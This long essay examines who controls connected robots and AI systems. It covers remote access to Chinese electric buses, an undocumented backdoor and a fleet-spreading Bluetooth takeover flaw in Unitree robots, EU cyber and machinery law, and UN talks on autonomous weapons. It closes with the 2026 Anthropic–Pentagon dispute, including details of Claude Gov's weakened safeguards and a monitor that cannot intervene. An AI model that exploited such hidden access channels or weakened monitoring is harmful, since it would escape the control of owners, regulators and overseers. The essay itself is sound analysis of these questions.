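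Ruter thought that it could supply those means itself. It had found only one route from outside to the bus's critical functions, so it expected the bus to be easy to isolate. It also planned to delay incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before they reached the bus. These measures would give a public transport company some power to see what is sent to its buses and to stop it. Breivik and Tjomsland are less confident. They say that Ruter's tests never demonstrated removing the SIM card and only suggested disconnecting the communications module. A modern vehicle may also have Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, satellite reception or a SIM built into a chip where nobody would notice it. They wrote in September 2026 that such measures were due to be tested that autumn, but that they could already say isolating a bus was not so simple.

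An operator that cuts the connection becomes more independent of the manufacturer but loses some of the support it paid for when it bought the bus. Some operators in the Helsinki region have disconnected their Yutong buses, according to MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"*, but the region's transport director, Johanna Wallin, warned that they lose remote diagnostics and that this may affect repairs under warranty.

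None of this is unique to Chinese companies. Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, said that anyone with the right access could in principle deactivate any electric bus whose software is online (Thubron, *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*). General Motors openly offers a service that can keep a stolen car from restarting (OKDIARIO, *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*). A British inquiry into about 700 Yutong buses also concluded that remote deactivation was "technically possible", though a source close to it said there was no evidence that it had happened (El HuffPost, *Alarma en Reino Unido*). The claim that developers keep remote access after the sale therefore seems well supported, at least for connected vehicles.

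Ruter compared its buses to a car from 2016 and expected the risk to grow as manufacturers add driver assistance and autonomy. That seems right, because a manufacturer that can strand a bus through access to its battery could also control how the bus drives if it had access to the steering software.

### A robot dog with an undocumented service

The Chinese company Unitree makes the Go1, a four-legged consumer robot. In March 2025, a group of security researchers reported in AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) that the robot contained an undocumented remote-access service. The service could give the manufacturer, and anyone else with the right key, complete remote control of the robot.

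In terms of the four powers, this finding is more serious than Ruter's. Ruter knew that its buses received updates, even if it didn't know how far the access went. heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* reports that the Go1's owners did not know the service existed, so they had no reason to look for it or ask Unitree to turn it off. A researcher publicly drew attention to the service in December 2023, and Unitree withdrew the key more than a year later. During that time, strangers with the key could in principle have had more control over a robot than its owner.

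Sources disagree on how serious the flaw was. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) called it critical, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the entry in a Spanish government cybersecurity institute's database, rates it medium, at 6.6 out of 10. The findings also don't show why the service was there. An engineer may have added it for maintenance and forgotten it. The reason matters less to an owner than the access itself, which was the same in any case.

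Researchers later found another flaw in newer Unitree robots, including two humanoids, the G1 and H1, according to Red Hot Cyber. It let outsiders take over a robot by Bluetooth, and because the attack could spread from robot to robot, an attacker might have gained control of a whole group. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that they published after the company stopped answering in July. Unitree then said that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon, according to Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*. The claim in that article's title comes from the founder of a robot security company, who has expertise in the subject but also a commercial interest in it.

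Owners had to wait for Unitree because only Unitree could issue the fix. The channel that gives a developer power over a robot is often also the only practical way to fix a security flaw that lets in someone more dangerous.

### Fleets, costs and late laws

A developer can change a whole fleet at once, as Serve's software change near bus shelters showed. A regulator with the legal power to order a change can also have it made in every robot within days, which would be impossible with mechanical machines that owners had to bring to a garage. Software updates therefore give more power to whoever can order them. At present this is usually the developer, because its engineers need nobody's permission, while a regulator generally needs evidence.

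The claim that few firms can afford to compete is the least certain of the five. Thubron describes Yutong as the world's largest bus maker by sales volume, with nearly 110,000 buses exported, yet it has only a little over 10% of the global market. Several companies make pavement robots, and anyone can download some of the models that turn images and instructions into movement, such as OpenVLA. The argument is stronger for the large general-purpose models. If dozens of robot makers come to rely on two or three of these, buyers will have many brands to choose from, but the companies that make the models will decide how most of the robots behave.

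Concentration can also build up in one place. Norway's public roads administration estimated that, without new measures, about 60% of the country's buses would by 2033 come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. The estimate appears in the Norwegian transport ministry's consultation paper *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (Samferdselsdepartementet, 2026). If one manufacturer controls most of a bus company's fleet, the existence of many other manufacturers worldwide gives that company little protection.

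The problem of late laws is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, the British scholar who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he advised decision-makers to prefer technologies that they can correct later and to keep their options open while they learn.

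Delivery robots fit the dilemma in Glendale, where the council wrote rules only after the robots had arrived, but not in Chicago, which issued permits first. Software also weakens the half of the dilemma that says late change is hard. An engineer might need only an afternoon to slow every robot arm in every kitchen by 40%, even years after the sale. Late change is much harder for everyone except the developer, so for robots the dilemma is less about timing than about who can send software updates. Some changes are still hard to reverse, such as a city selling off its old buses or a hospital ceasing to employ porters.

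Norway acted early and firmly on city buses, requiring public buyers to choose zero-emission vehicles. The Ministry of Transport (Samferdselsdepartementet) now says that this requirement helped to raise the share of buses from countries outside Norway's security cooperation. In solving the problem they foresaw, legislators unintentionally gave control to foreign manufacturers. Unlike in the usual case, the law did not come too late, and an earlier one would not have helped if it still governed the wrong power.

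### What European law requires

Two European Union laws address parts of the gap. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include most connected robots. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. This duty also applies to products already on the market. From 11 December 2027, new products must meet the Act's main requirements, including protection against unauthorised access and security updates, normally for at least five years.

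The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, concerns physical safety. A machine's control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to make the machine dangerous. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its safety-critical software, whether legitimate or not. If software that develops its own behaviour performs a safety function, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record the software's safety decisions. Authorities can request these records for a year. People must also be able to correct such a machine at all times.

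An undocumented service like the Go1's would probably fail these requirements, and authorities could demand some of the records they now lack. This helps the public see more of how developers control robots, but it does much less about a channel that the developer documents and secures well. The Cyber Resilience Act protects such a channel from outsiders but leaves the developer in control of it, and in effect requires the developer to keep it open to deliver updates. Users can postpone or decline automatic security updates, but they then lose the protection those updates provide.

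Neither law covers buses or robotaxis, which come under separate rules for approving vehicles. Those rules also require manufacturers to manage cybersecurity and software updates, but a bus can meet them even if its maker is able to disable it. Breivik and Tjomsland accept that the buses bought so far met every official requirement, but say the requirements date from a time when everyone took trust in the suppliers for granted.

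### Whose reasons should count

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons a robot should respond to. In the kitchen, the faster arm tracked the owners' reasons quite well, because the developer had listened when they wanted the dishes done sooner. The arm also tracked the developer's interest in fewer complaints, but it did not track the child's reasons.

Each candidate has some claim to control. The developer has records from thousands of kitchens and knows about accidents that no single owner would expect, but it also profits from selling robots. The owner knows what he wants done in his own home, and it would be intolerable for him to need a council's permission to choose the order in which a robot washes the plates. People who merely encounter the robot bear some of the risk without having chosen to. But they are scattered and disagree among themselves, and the voters who write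 the rules may live nowhere near the robots.

A sensible division of control would depend on who bears the consequences. The robot should track the owner's reasons when a choice affects only him. When a choice puts other people at risk, public rules should set the limit, and the developer should have discretion only within that limit and be accountable for how it uses that discretion. This division would have settled the question of the arm, but it doesn't settle every case, because many choices affect both the owner and other people. If the robot detects the owner hitting someone, his reasons for privacy conflict with the public's reasons for wanting a report, and a rule requiring every household robot to report on its owner would create a new danger.

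Baum and colleagues offer part of an answer for software agents. They hold that reasonable people who think carefully may still write different instructions for the same agent, so others must be able to challenge the instructions, and people whom the agent affects should contribute when someone reviews what it did. This improves on leaving everything to the person who gives the orders, but that person still writes the instructions and decides what to do about the comments. Residents of Glendale could comment too, and their complaint had force because the council could end the robots' permission. A challenge amounts to control only if someone other than the developer or the owner can rule on it.

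### The kindly developer

Suppose the kitchen robot's developer is conscientious, tests every update on a child-sized dummy and has never misused its access. Philosophers in the republican tradition would say that something is still wrong. The best-known modern statement of that tradition is *Republicanism* (1997) by the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit. A slave with a kind master may never receive a cruel order, but he is not free, because the master could give one at any time, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit calls this domination, which means being exposed to another's power to interfere when nobody can check that power.

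Applied to robots, the argument is that a developer dominates people when it can change or stop machines they depend on or live alongside without having to answer to them. A good record doesn't prevent this, because the developer could change its mind, be sold or receive an order from a government. The remedy is to force the developer to act within rules that the affected people can contest, which need not mean taking its power away.

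Many people will find the comparison with slavery overblown, because a master owns the slave's whole life, whereas the owner of a dishwashing robot can put it away and wash the dishes himself. That is a good reply for owners who have an alternative, but a weaker one for a city that would have to evacuate people in buses that a manufacturer could stop. It is weaker still for a pedestrian, who can't put away other people's robots. How far someone is dominated seems to depend on how much they would lose by leaving, and whether anyone can call the developer to account if they stay.

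People also disagree about why a developer's unused power is bad. Someone who cares only about outcomes will treat it as a risk, equal to the chance of misuse multiplied by the harm. Samferdselsdepartementet repeats a judgement that Chinese actors are unlikely to launch direct cyberattacks on their own vehicle brands, which on this view is a reason to worry less. A republican would object to Yutong's access even if the chance of an attack were zero. In practice the two views usually lead to the same precautions, and differ only for a developer that everyone has excellent reason to trust. Such developers are presumably rare and hard to identify from outside.

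A more troubling reply is that expert developers may control robots better than voters would. Most people have never thought about the braking distance of a robot arm. After one frightening video, they might demand a speed limit so low that delivery robots block pavements for twice as long and get in the way of the wheelchair users they were supposed to avoid. The Norwegian ministry concedes that it lacks the knowledge to judge whether technical changes to buses are possible or worthwhile. If it ordered changes anyway, it could easily make the buses less reliable.

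This is a strong reason to let experts design the arm, but it doesn't show that they should make the final decision about how fast it moves. An engineer can estimate that the faster arm will cause, say, three more injuries a year among a million robots and save each owner ten minutes a day. Engineering expertise can't settle whether the time saved is worth the injuries, and the engineer's employer has an interest in the answer. The public can control such decisions without voting on every update. Voters can leave them to a specialist agency, require it to publish its reasons, and replace its leaders if it does badly. Where the developer's judgement really is better, the developer should usually be able to persuade such an agency. If the agency is ignorant or controlled by the industry, the public would have little control in practice, and leaving the decision to experts inside the company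 might then do less harm.

Majorities can dominate people as well. A disabled customer in Glendale who relied on the robots would have been at the mercy of a three-to-two vote. Courts and rights of appeal exist to protect people like her, which is another reason public control has to include more than elections.

### Competition, open designs, liability and procurement

Competition is one of several forces that work against developers, and it helps customers when they can leave. If one maker's kitchen robot records too much, buyers may choose another, and the threat of losing them can be enough to improve the maker's behaviour. But the granddaughter isn't a customer, and companies may compete for owners by making the robots' arms faster. Switching is harder when one country's products are ahead. Ruter has put off its zero-emission target by three years because of poor roads, which may give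 it more time to choose European buses. Its communications director, Elisabeth Skarsbø Moen, said that Europe's industry had failed to keep up with Chinese technology (Viseth (2026), in *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa*). Even a successful switch would mostly change which company holds the channel.

Open designs go further, because owners and independent engineers can read the software, repair it and run it without the developer's servers. But these designs do more to protect users from developers than to protect the public from either group. Careless owners can change the software too, and someone who can remove a hidden remote service can also remove the speed limit. If a regulator discovers a fault, there is nobody it can order to fix it in every home.

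Liability law gives rights to people who never bought the robot. Under a new European directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, manufacturers can be liable for software defects, including those that arise after the sale while the product is still under their control. A developer that keeps control of updates therefore remains exposed to liability. If the faster arm injured the child, her family could sue. But courts act after the injury, and lawsuits do little about small, widespread harms, such as a thousand people each stepping off the pavement. A developer facing large claims may also increase its control over the robot, for example by forbidding repairs it hasn't approved.

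Public procurement is probably the most promising of these forces, because a public buyer can withhold payment until its conditions are met. It could insist on approving updates itself, on keeping the keys, or on the robot working for a month without any connection to its maker. Norwegian law already lets counties set security requirements, and an amendment in force since 1 July 2026 makes that explicit. Yet the transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, has indications that counties seldom use the power. It proposes guidance and an exemption from the zero-emission rule where security requires it, with comments due by 19 November 2026. The transport minister, Jon-Ivar Nygård, said that the country must not become too dependent on one supplier or country, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). A committee report from Stortinget (2026), the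 Norwegian parliament, records a proposal to repeal the zero-emission rule entirely.

This process is slow, and the result may be worse for the climate, but it is public control. Officials published their reasoning, people can object, and elected members can overrule the ministry. It works because counties buy nearly all of Norway's bus services, whereas no public body buys household robots on behalf of everyone who might encounter them in a home.

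### Robots that nobody controls

Taking control away from developers doesn't necessarily give it to the public, and the later Unitree flaw shows how both might lose it. One of the researchers, Andreas Makris, told IEEE RAS that an attacker could implant software that sends out data and blocks new firmware from being installed, without the user knowing. The developer could then issue a working fix that the robot never installed, even if a regulator had ordered it, and the owner would believe the robot was up to date.

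A business failure could have a similar result without an attacker. Suppose the company behind the kitchen robot goes bankrupt after selling 50,000 of them, and the software runs on the robot itself. The arms keep moving at 0.8 metres a second. Nobody receives the accident records or can send an update, and there is no company left for a court to order to slow the robots down. Owners can still switch their robots off, but only if they hear that they should. A legislature could prepare for this by requiring developers to deposit their software and update keys with a trustee, who would release them to a regulator or a successor if the company failed. The deposit would need strong protection, because anyone who stole the keys would gain control of all 50,000 robots.

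## Autonomous weapons and the rules on human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but for most of that time they could not agree on what counts as one. On 4 September 2026 they settled on a description, which came from a group of experts representing the member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Under this description, roughly, a weapon is autonomous if it can identify, select and attack targets without a human taking part in those tasks.

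### A gun, a piloted drone and a drone that hunts

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot chooses the target and fires, even if the drone flies itself to the area. A missile-defence gun on a warship probably is one. Once a sailor switches it on, its radar finds incoming missiles and the gun selects which to shoot. It can do this with fixed rules and no artificial intelligence. People usually think of an autonomous weapon as a drone that patrols an area and attacks anything it classifies as a tank. Whoever launched it may not know which vehicle it will hit, when or where.

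According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the description depends on what a system is capable of doing. He said the group had rejected proposals to define autonomous weapons by their purpose or primary function. A drone with both a piloted and an autonomous mode therefore seems to meet the description even when the pilot makes every choice.

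The description excludes weapons that attack a specific group of targets chosen by the people planning the attack, such as a particular enemy formation. It therefore probably excludes a missile that homes in on a ship the launch crew selected. But a weapon is autonomous if people specify only a category of target, such as tanks, and the software decides which ones to attack.

### What is known about attacks

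Activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in some conflicts, though not widely (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports concerns about weapons with autonomous capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and says the degree of human oversight varies. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how much humans were involved in a given attack.

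This uncertainty is hard for outsiders to resolve. A video of a drone hitting a lorry looks much the same whether a pilot steered it all the way, a pilot chose the lorry and software flew the last few hundred metres, or software chose the lorry. The drone's records would show which happened, but armies have little reason to publish them. The best-known earlier case has the same problem. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had attacked retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself.

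Israel reportedly used a system called Lavender in Gaza to suggest people as targets. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay from the Lieber Institute, West Point's institute for the law of war, repeats accounts that Lavender generated tens of thousands of names, that operators often spent about 20 seconds on each, and that about 10% of the suggestions were wrong. The Israeli military disputed the accounts when journalists first published them in 2024. If the accounts are right, an operator working at that speed would get through 180 names an hour, about 18 of them wrong, and would have little chance of finding the mistakes.

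Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a human approved each strike. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore exclude it, even though the people approving those strikes may have had less control over what happened next than a sailor who switches on an autonomous missile-defence gun.

### Why many states want a rule on control

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take feasible precautions. They also forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Supporters of a treaty doubt that a machine can make these judgements. A camera may recognise a rifle, but it is harder to tell whether the man holding it is a soldier, a farmer guarding sheep, or someone trying to surrender. Comparing harm with advantage is harder still, because the value of destroying a bridge depends on the commander's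 plan, which may have changed since the drone took off.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, whereas a bullet follows a predictable path. In the ICRC's view, existing law already requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons, so a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate is a legal problem even if it has not yet hit anyone.

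Panama's delegate told the expert group that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. This is Sparrow's responsibility gap, and it has the same limits here. For example, a commander who releases a tank-hunting drone over a crowded town is reckless and can be held responsible for it.

The objection from dignity would remain even if autonomous weapons never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, citing the loss of human dignity and algorithmic bias among its reasons. On this view, a person should not die because a sensor reading matched a profile, with no human having considered whether to kill them. Many people share this intuition, though it is hard to explain why firing a shell at a map reference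 shows any more respect for the people it kills. The objection also has little force against autonomous guns that shoot at missiles rather than people.

### Why others oppose a new treaty

Opponents of further restrictions mostly accept that humans must stay responsible. Russia told a meeting in September that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The statement is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, another automatic transcript. The United States likewise argues that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters.

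Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and hardly anyone disputes this. General law also applied to mines and blinding lasers, and states still wrote specific rules about them. Austria worries that without common rules, each country will interpret the law for itself. A state could then decide that switching on a weapon over a city for a week was enough control, and there would be no agreed text to the contrary.

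The United States also fears that fixed standards would hold back its forces against enemies who ignore them. Although a treaty would bind its members equally, they would have trouble checking on one another. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software requires human approval before it fires, and an update could remove that requirement overnight. This seems to me the best practical objection to a treaty, though states have made other rules about conduct in war, such as the ban on killing prisoners, that are no easier to verify in advance.

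Russia says autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war, which is similar to Arkin's old hope that robots would fight more lawfully than frightened soldiers. That may prove right for some tasks, but learned vision gets worse in unfamiliar conditions, as the tests on robot arms showed. An enemy has good reason to create such conditions with smoke, decoys and paint, so a weapon's accuracy on a test range is weak evidence of its accuracy against people trying to fool it.

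Speed is a stronger argument. If five missiles approach a ship at 300 metres a second and its radar first detects them 6 kilometres away, the crew has 20 seconds, or four seconds per missile, to identify them, decide and fire. Singapore told the expert group that nobody could intervene meaningfully in air defence at that pace. It was objecting to a proposal that humans should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation.

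But this objection is to constant control, which the ICRC does not ask for. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate says that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The captain can do that by switching the gun on only when missiles are likely and no airliners are near.

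The ICRC (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans directly, and would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military "by nature". Tanks and incoming missiles are military by nature. A school where soldiers are sleeping is not, because it is a target only while they use it and may be protected again by the time the weapon arrives. Under these rules, the missile-defence gun would probably be lawful, the tank-hunting drone might be lawful if its user limited it properly, and a drone that hunted people would be banned.

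### Is a reliable weapon a controlled one?

Some people hold that reliable autonomous operation is itself a form of human control. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a particular tank without destroying the houses around it. An artillery crew that obeys every order may still miss by 50 metres, while an autonomous drone hits only the tank and needs no orders after launch. If control means getting the intended result, the commander has more of it with the drone. Israel made a related point to the expert group, saying that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously.

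The tracking condition allows control without a human in the loop, and a crew that fires a gun by hand may have little control over where the shell lands. But a weapon's reliability depends on where it is used. Suppose, for example, that a drone recognises 99% of tanks, mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, and attacks everything it takes for a tank.

| Area | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
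|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 10 | 20 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| Edge of a town | 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 10 |

The same drone with the same software hits civilians in about one attack in 50 in the desert and about one in two near the town. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy in both places. The person who chooses the area holds most of the control that matters here, and needs to know the error rate and roughly how many civilian vehicles to expect.

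Reliability also concerns what the weapon was built to do, whereas control has to cover reasons that come up later. A drone that reliably destroys tanks will kill the tank's crew even if they climb out and raise their hands. To track the commander's reasons, the drone would have to detect the surrender and hold fire, or the commander would need a way to call it off.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

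American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than "meaningful human control". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgment over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing and legal reviews.

A careful commander might satisfy both phrases in the same way. But a person can exercise judgement entirely before launch, by studying the area and deciding that the weapon is suitable for it, while "control" suggests some continuing power over what happens. The word "appropriate" also doesn't specify how much judgement is needed. In the American view, that depends on the system and the mission, so a defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input while it operates than a munition that circles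 over a city looking for a target.

That flexibility is sensible, since no single rule about reaction times could suit both weapons. But the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate. The Lieber Institute essay, though broadly sympathetic to the American position, warns that without stronger safeguards the standard could become a formality in a long war, and cites Gaza as an example.

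The essay, published in May 2026, treats the 2023 version of the directive as current. By then the Pentagon had begun to insist on "any lawful use" of the AI models it buys, but the essay mentions no change to the directive. Because the directive is departmental policy, it is a limit the executive places on itself, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### What the experts agreed

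In March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. On the last day of the September talks, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the outcome was still in doubt. The group adopted its report that night, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

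The agreed wording requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. Earlier drafts used "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and delegates fought over the change in word order. In the old version, "human" could describe both nouns, and Israel objected that this could lead readers to expect continuing human control over the weapon. In the new version, "human" clearly describes only the judgment, so the control could be a technical limit in the software. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to apply to both. Greece also preferred the old order, but accepted the new one because it thought the surrounding text made clear that humans exercise the control.

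Italy later explained that humans may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control or as creating any new legal standard. On that reading, it would be hard to build a weapon that satisfied existing law but failed the requirement. Supporters of a treaty can still point out that the United States and Russia, though not obliged to, have now accepted a text in which control is necessary.

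*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), an earlier draft, included a provision that states "shall refrain from manufacturing" or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. On 3 September the group's chair removed that paragraph. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. It matters particularly for developers, because a rule against making a weapon applies to the company that builds it, while a rule about using it applies mainly to the army.

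### From training data to activation

The agreed elements include measures at various stages of a weapon's life, which is useful because the people involved have different powers over it. For the tank-hunting drone, they would be roughly as follows.

| Stage | Who decides | What they can control |
|---|---|---|
| Training and design | Developer | What the software learns to recognise, and whether a human can call off an attack |
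| Testing and legal review | Developer and government | Whether the drone is fit for use, and in which conditions |
| Planning | Commander | The types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks |
| Activation | Operator | Whether conditions still match the plan |
| Flight | Operator, if the radio link holds | Whether to abort |
| Update | Developer and government | Whether the drone that was tested is still the drone in use |

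Jamming often cuts radio links in war, so the operator may have no power over the drone once it is flying. Control then depends on the stages before launch, and much of what the commander can do depends on the developer. A commander can confine the drone to one valley only if somebody built it to respect a boundary, and can estimate the danger to civilian vehicles only if somebody measured how often it mistakes them for tanks.

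This requires developers to train the system on the tractors, buses and ambulances of the place where the drone will fly, in winter as well as summer. They also have to test the drone against decoys and report the results in a form that a commander can use at short notice. During the talks, one delegation wanted to restore the word "realistic" to a passage on simulations, according to the United Nations. The word is worth including because a simulation with clear skies and no deception could produce a high score that was of very little use to the commander.

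The chair softened another duty on 3 September. An earlier draft would have required states to ensure that people understand the weapon. He changed this to ensuring that the weapon can be understood, because understanding itself is difficult to guarantee. A developer could meet the new version by writing a good manual, even if no commander read it, but this would not satisfy the tracing condition.

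The text's largest omission is updates. France said afterwards that it lacked rules on legal reviews of modified systems and on weapons that change their own mission parameters. The United States also wanted more time on when and how states should review modifications. Suppose lawyers approve the drone in January, and in March the developer retrains its software to recognise a new type of tank. The new version may also be worse at recognising buses. Unless someone repeats the tests, the commander is relying on an approval of the old software. Outsiders may find this hard to check, and Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

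### Geneva, November 2026

The experts' text left open whether it would become law. In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons, according to Anews. The committee decides by majority vote, and such a resolution can't oblige any state to negotiate.

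The Convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiations on binding rules. Estimates of how many countries supported a treaty there range from more than 95 to over 100. The conference gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 instead of starting negotiations. The group is to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. The instrument could become a binding protocol to the Convention or remain a political document.

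Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference agreed to "develop" a pact after some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

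Reports differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia blocked formal negotiations. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying the Guardian, says that Russia drew out the talks and that the United States also did not support binding rules. Khaama Press adds Israel to the opponents. Türkiye had said in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, and India had asked for more time to deliberate. China, often grouped with the opponents, had asked only for a mandate acceptable to all. Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which drones are widely used, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

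The conference decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can stop a proposal, and a treaty needs the agreement of the states that are building the weapons. Russia's objection was enough by itself to stop the proposal, but removing it would not necessarily have produced a treaty. At the previous Review Conference, in 2021, resistance from Russia, the United States and others also sent the subject back to the experts.

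The rule keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, and a text they accept is more likely to affect the weapons they build. South Korea and South Africa both pointed out this advantage, in different ways. Supporters of a treaty could probably get stronger rules by going to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough to open negotiations, or by writing a treaty among themselves, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would not bind three of the countries best able to build such weapons.

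## The 2026 dispute over whether an AI developer may limit military use

While governments argued in Geneva about a treaty on autonomous weapons, the American company Anthropic tried to restrict such weapons by contract. American intelligence and defence agencies have used its general-purpose AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic supplied Claude on the condition that nobody used it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both conditions, and blacklisted the company when it refused. One federal court has ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon.

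The dispute is relevant to robots because a weapon could use an AI model like Claude to choose targets. Developers also seldom have to disclose what they can still do to a model after handing it over, but this case produced sworn evidence about it.

### Two conditions in a contract

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) contains the fullest account of the facts, based largely on evidence that neither side disputed.

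Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, it runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and it makes customers agree to a usage policy. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a separate version, Claude Gov, in which those safeguards are much weaker. A monitor gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't affect what the model does.

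The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Lin calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so the company might never have found out if an officer had broken the agreement.

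The Pentagon did not object to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two limits.

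Anthropic had different reasons for its limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, though a better model might one day be. It opposed mass surveillance because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, a problem that a better model would make worse.

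On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum on AI strategy that instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract to buy AI services. Such a provision lets the military use a service for anything the law allows. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and the main American rule on them, Directive 3000.09, is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

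### An ultimatum and two lawsuits

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since Claude would have to be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

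Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, justified the designation in a four-page memo. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

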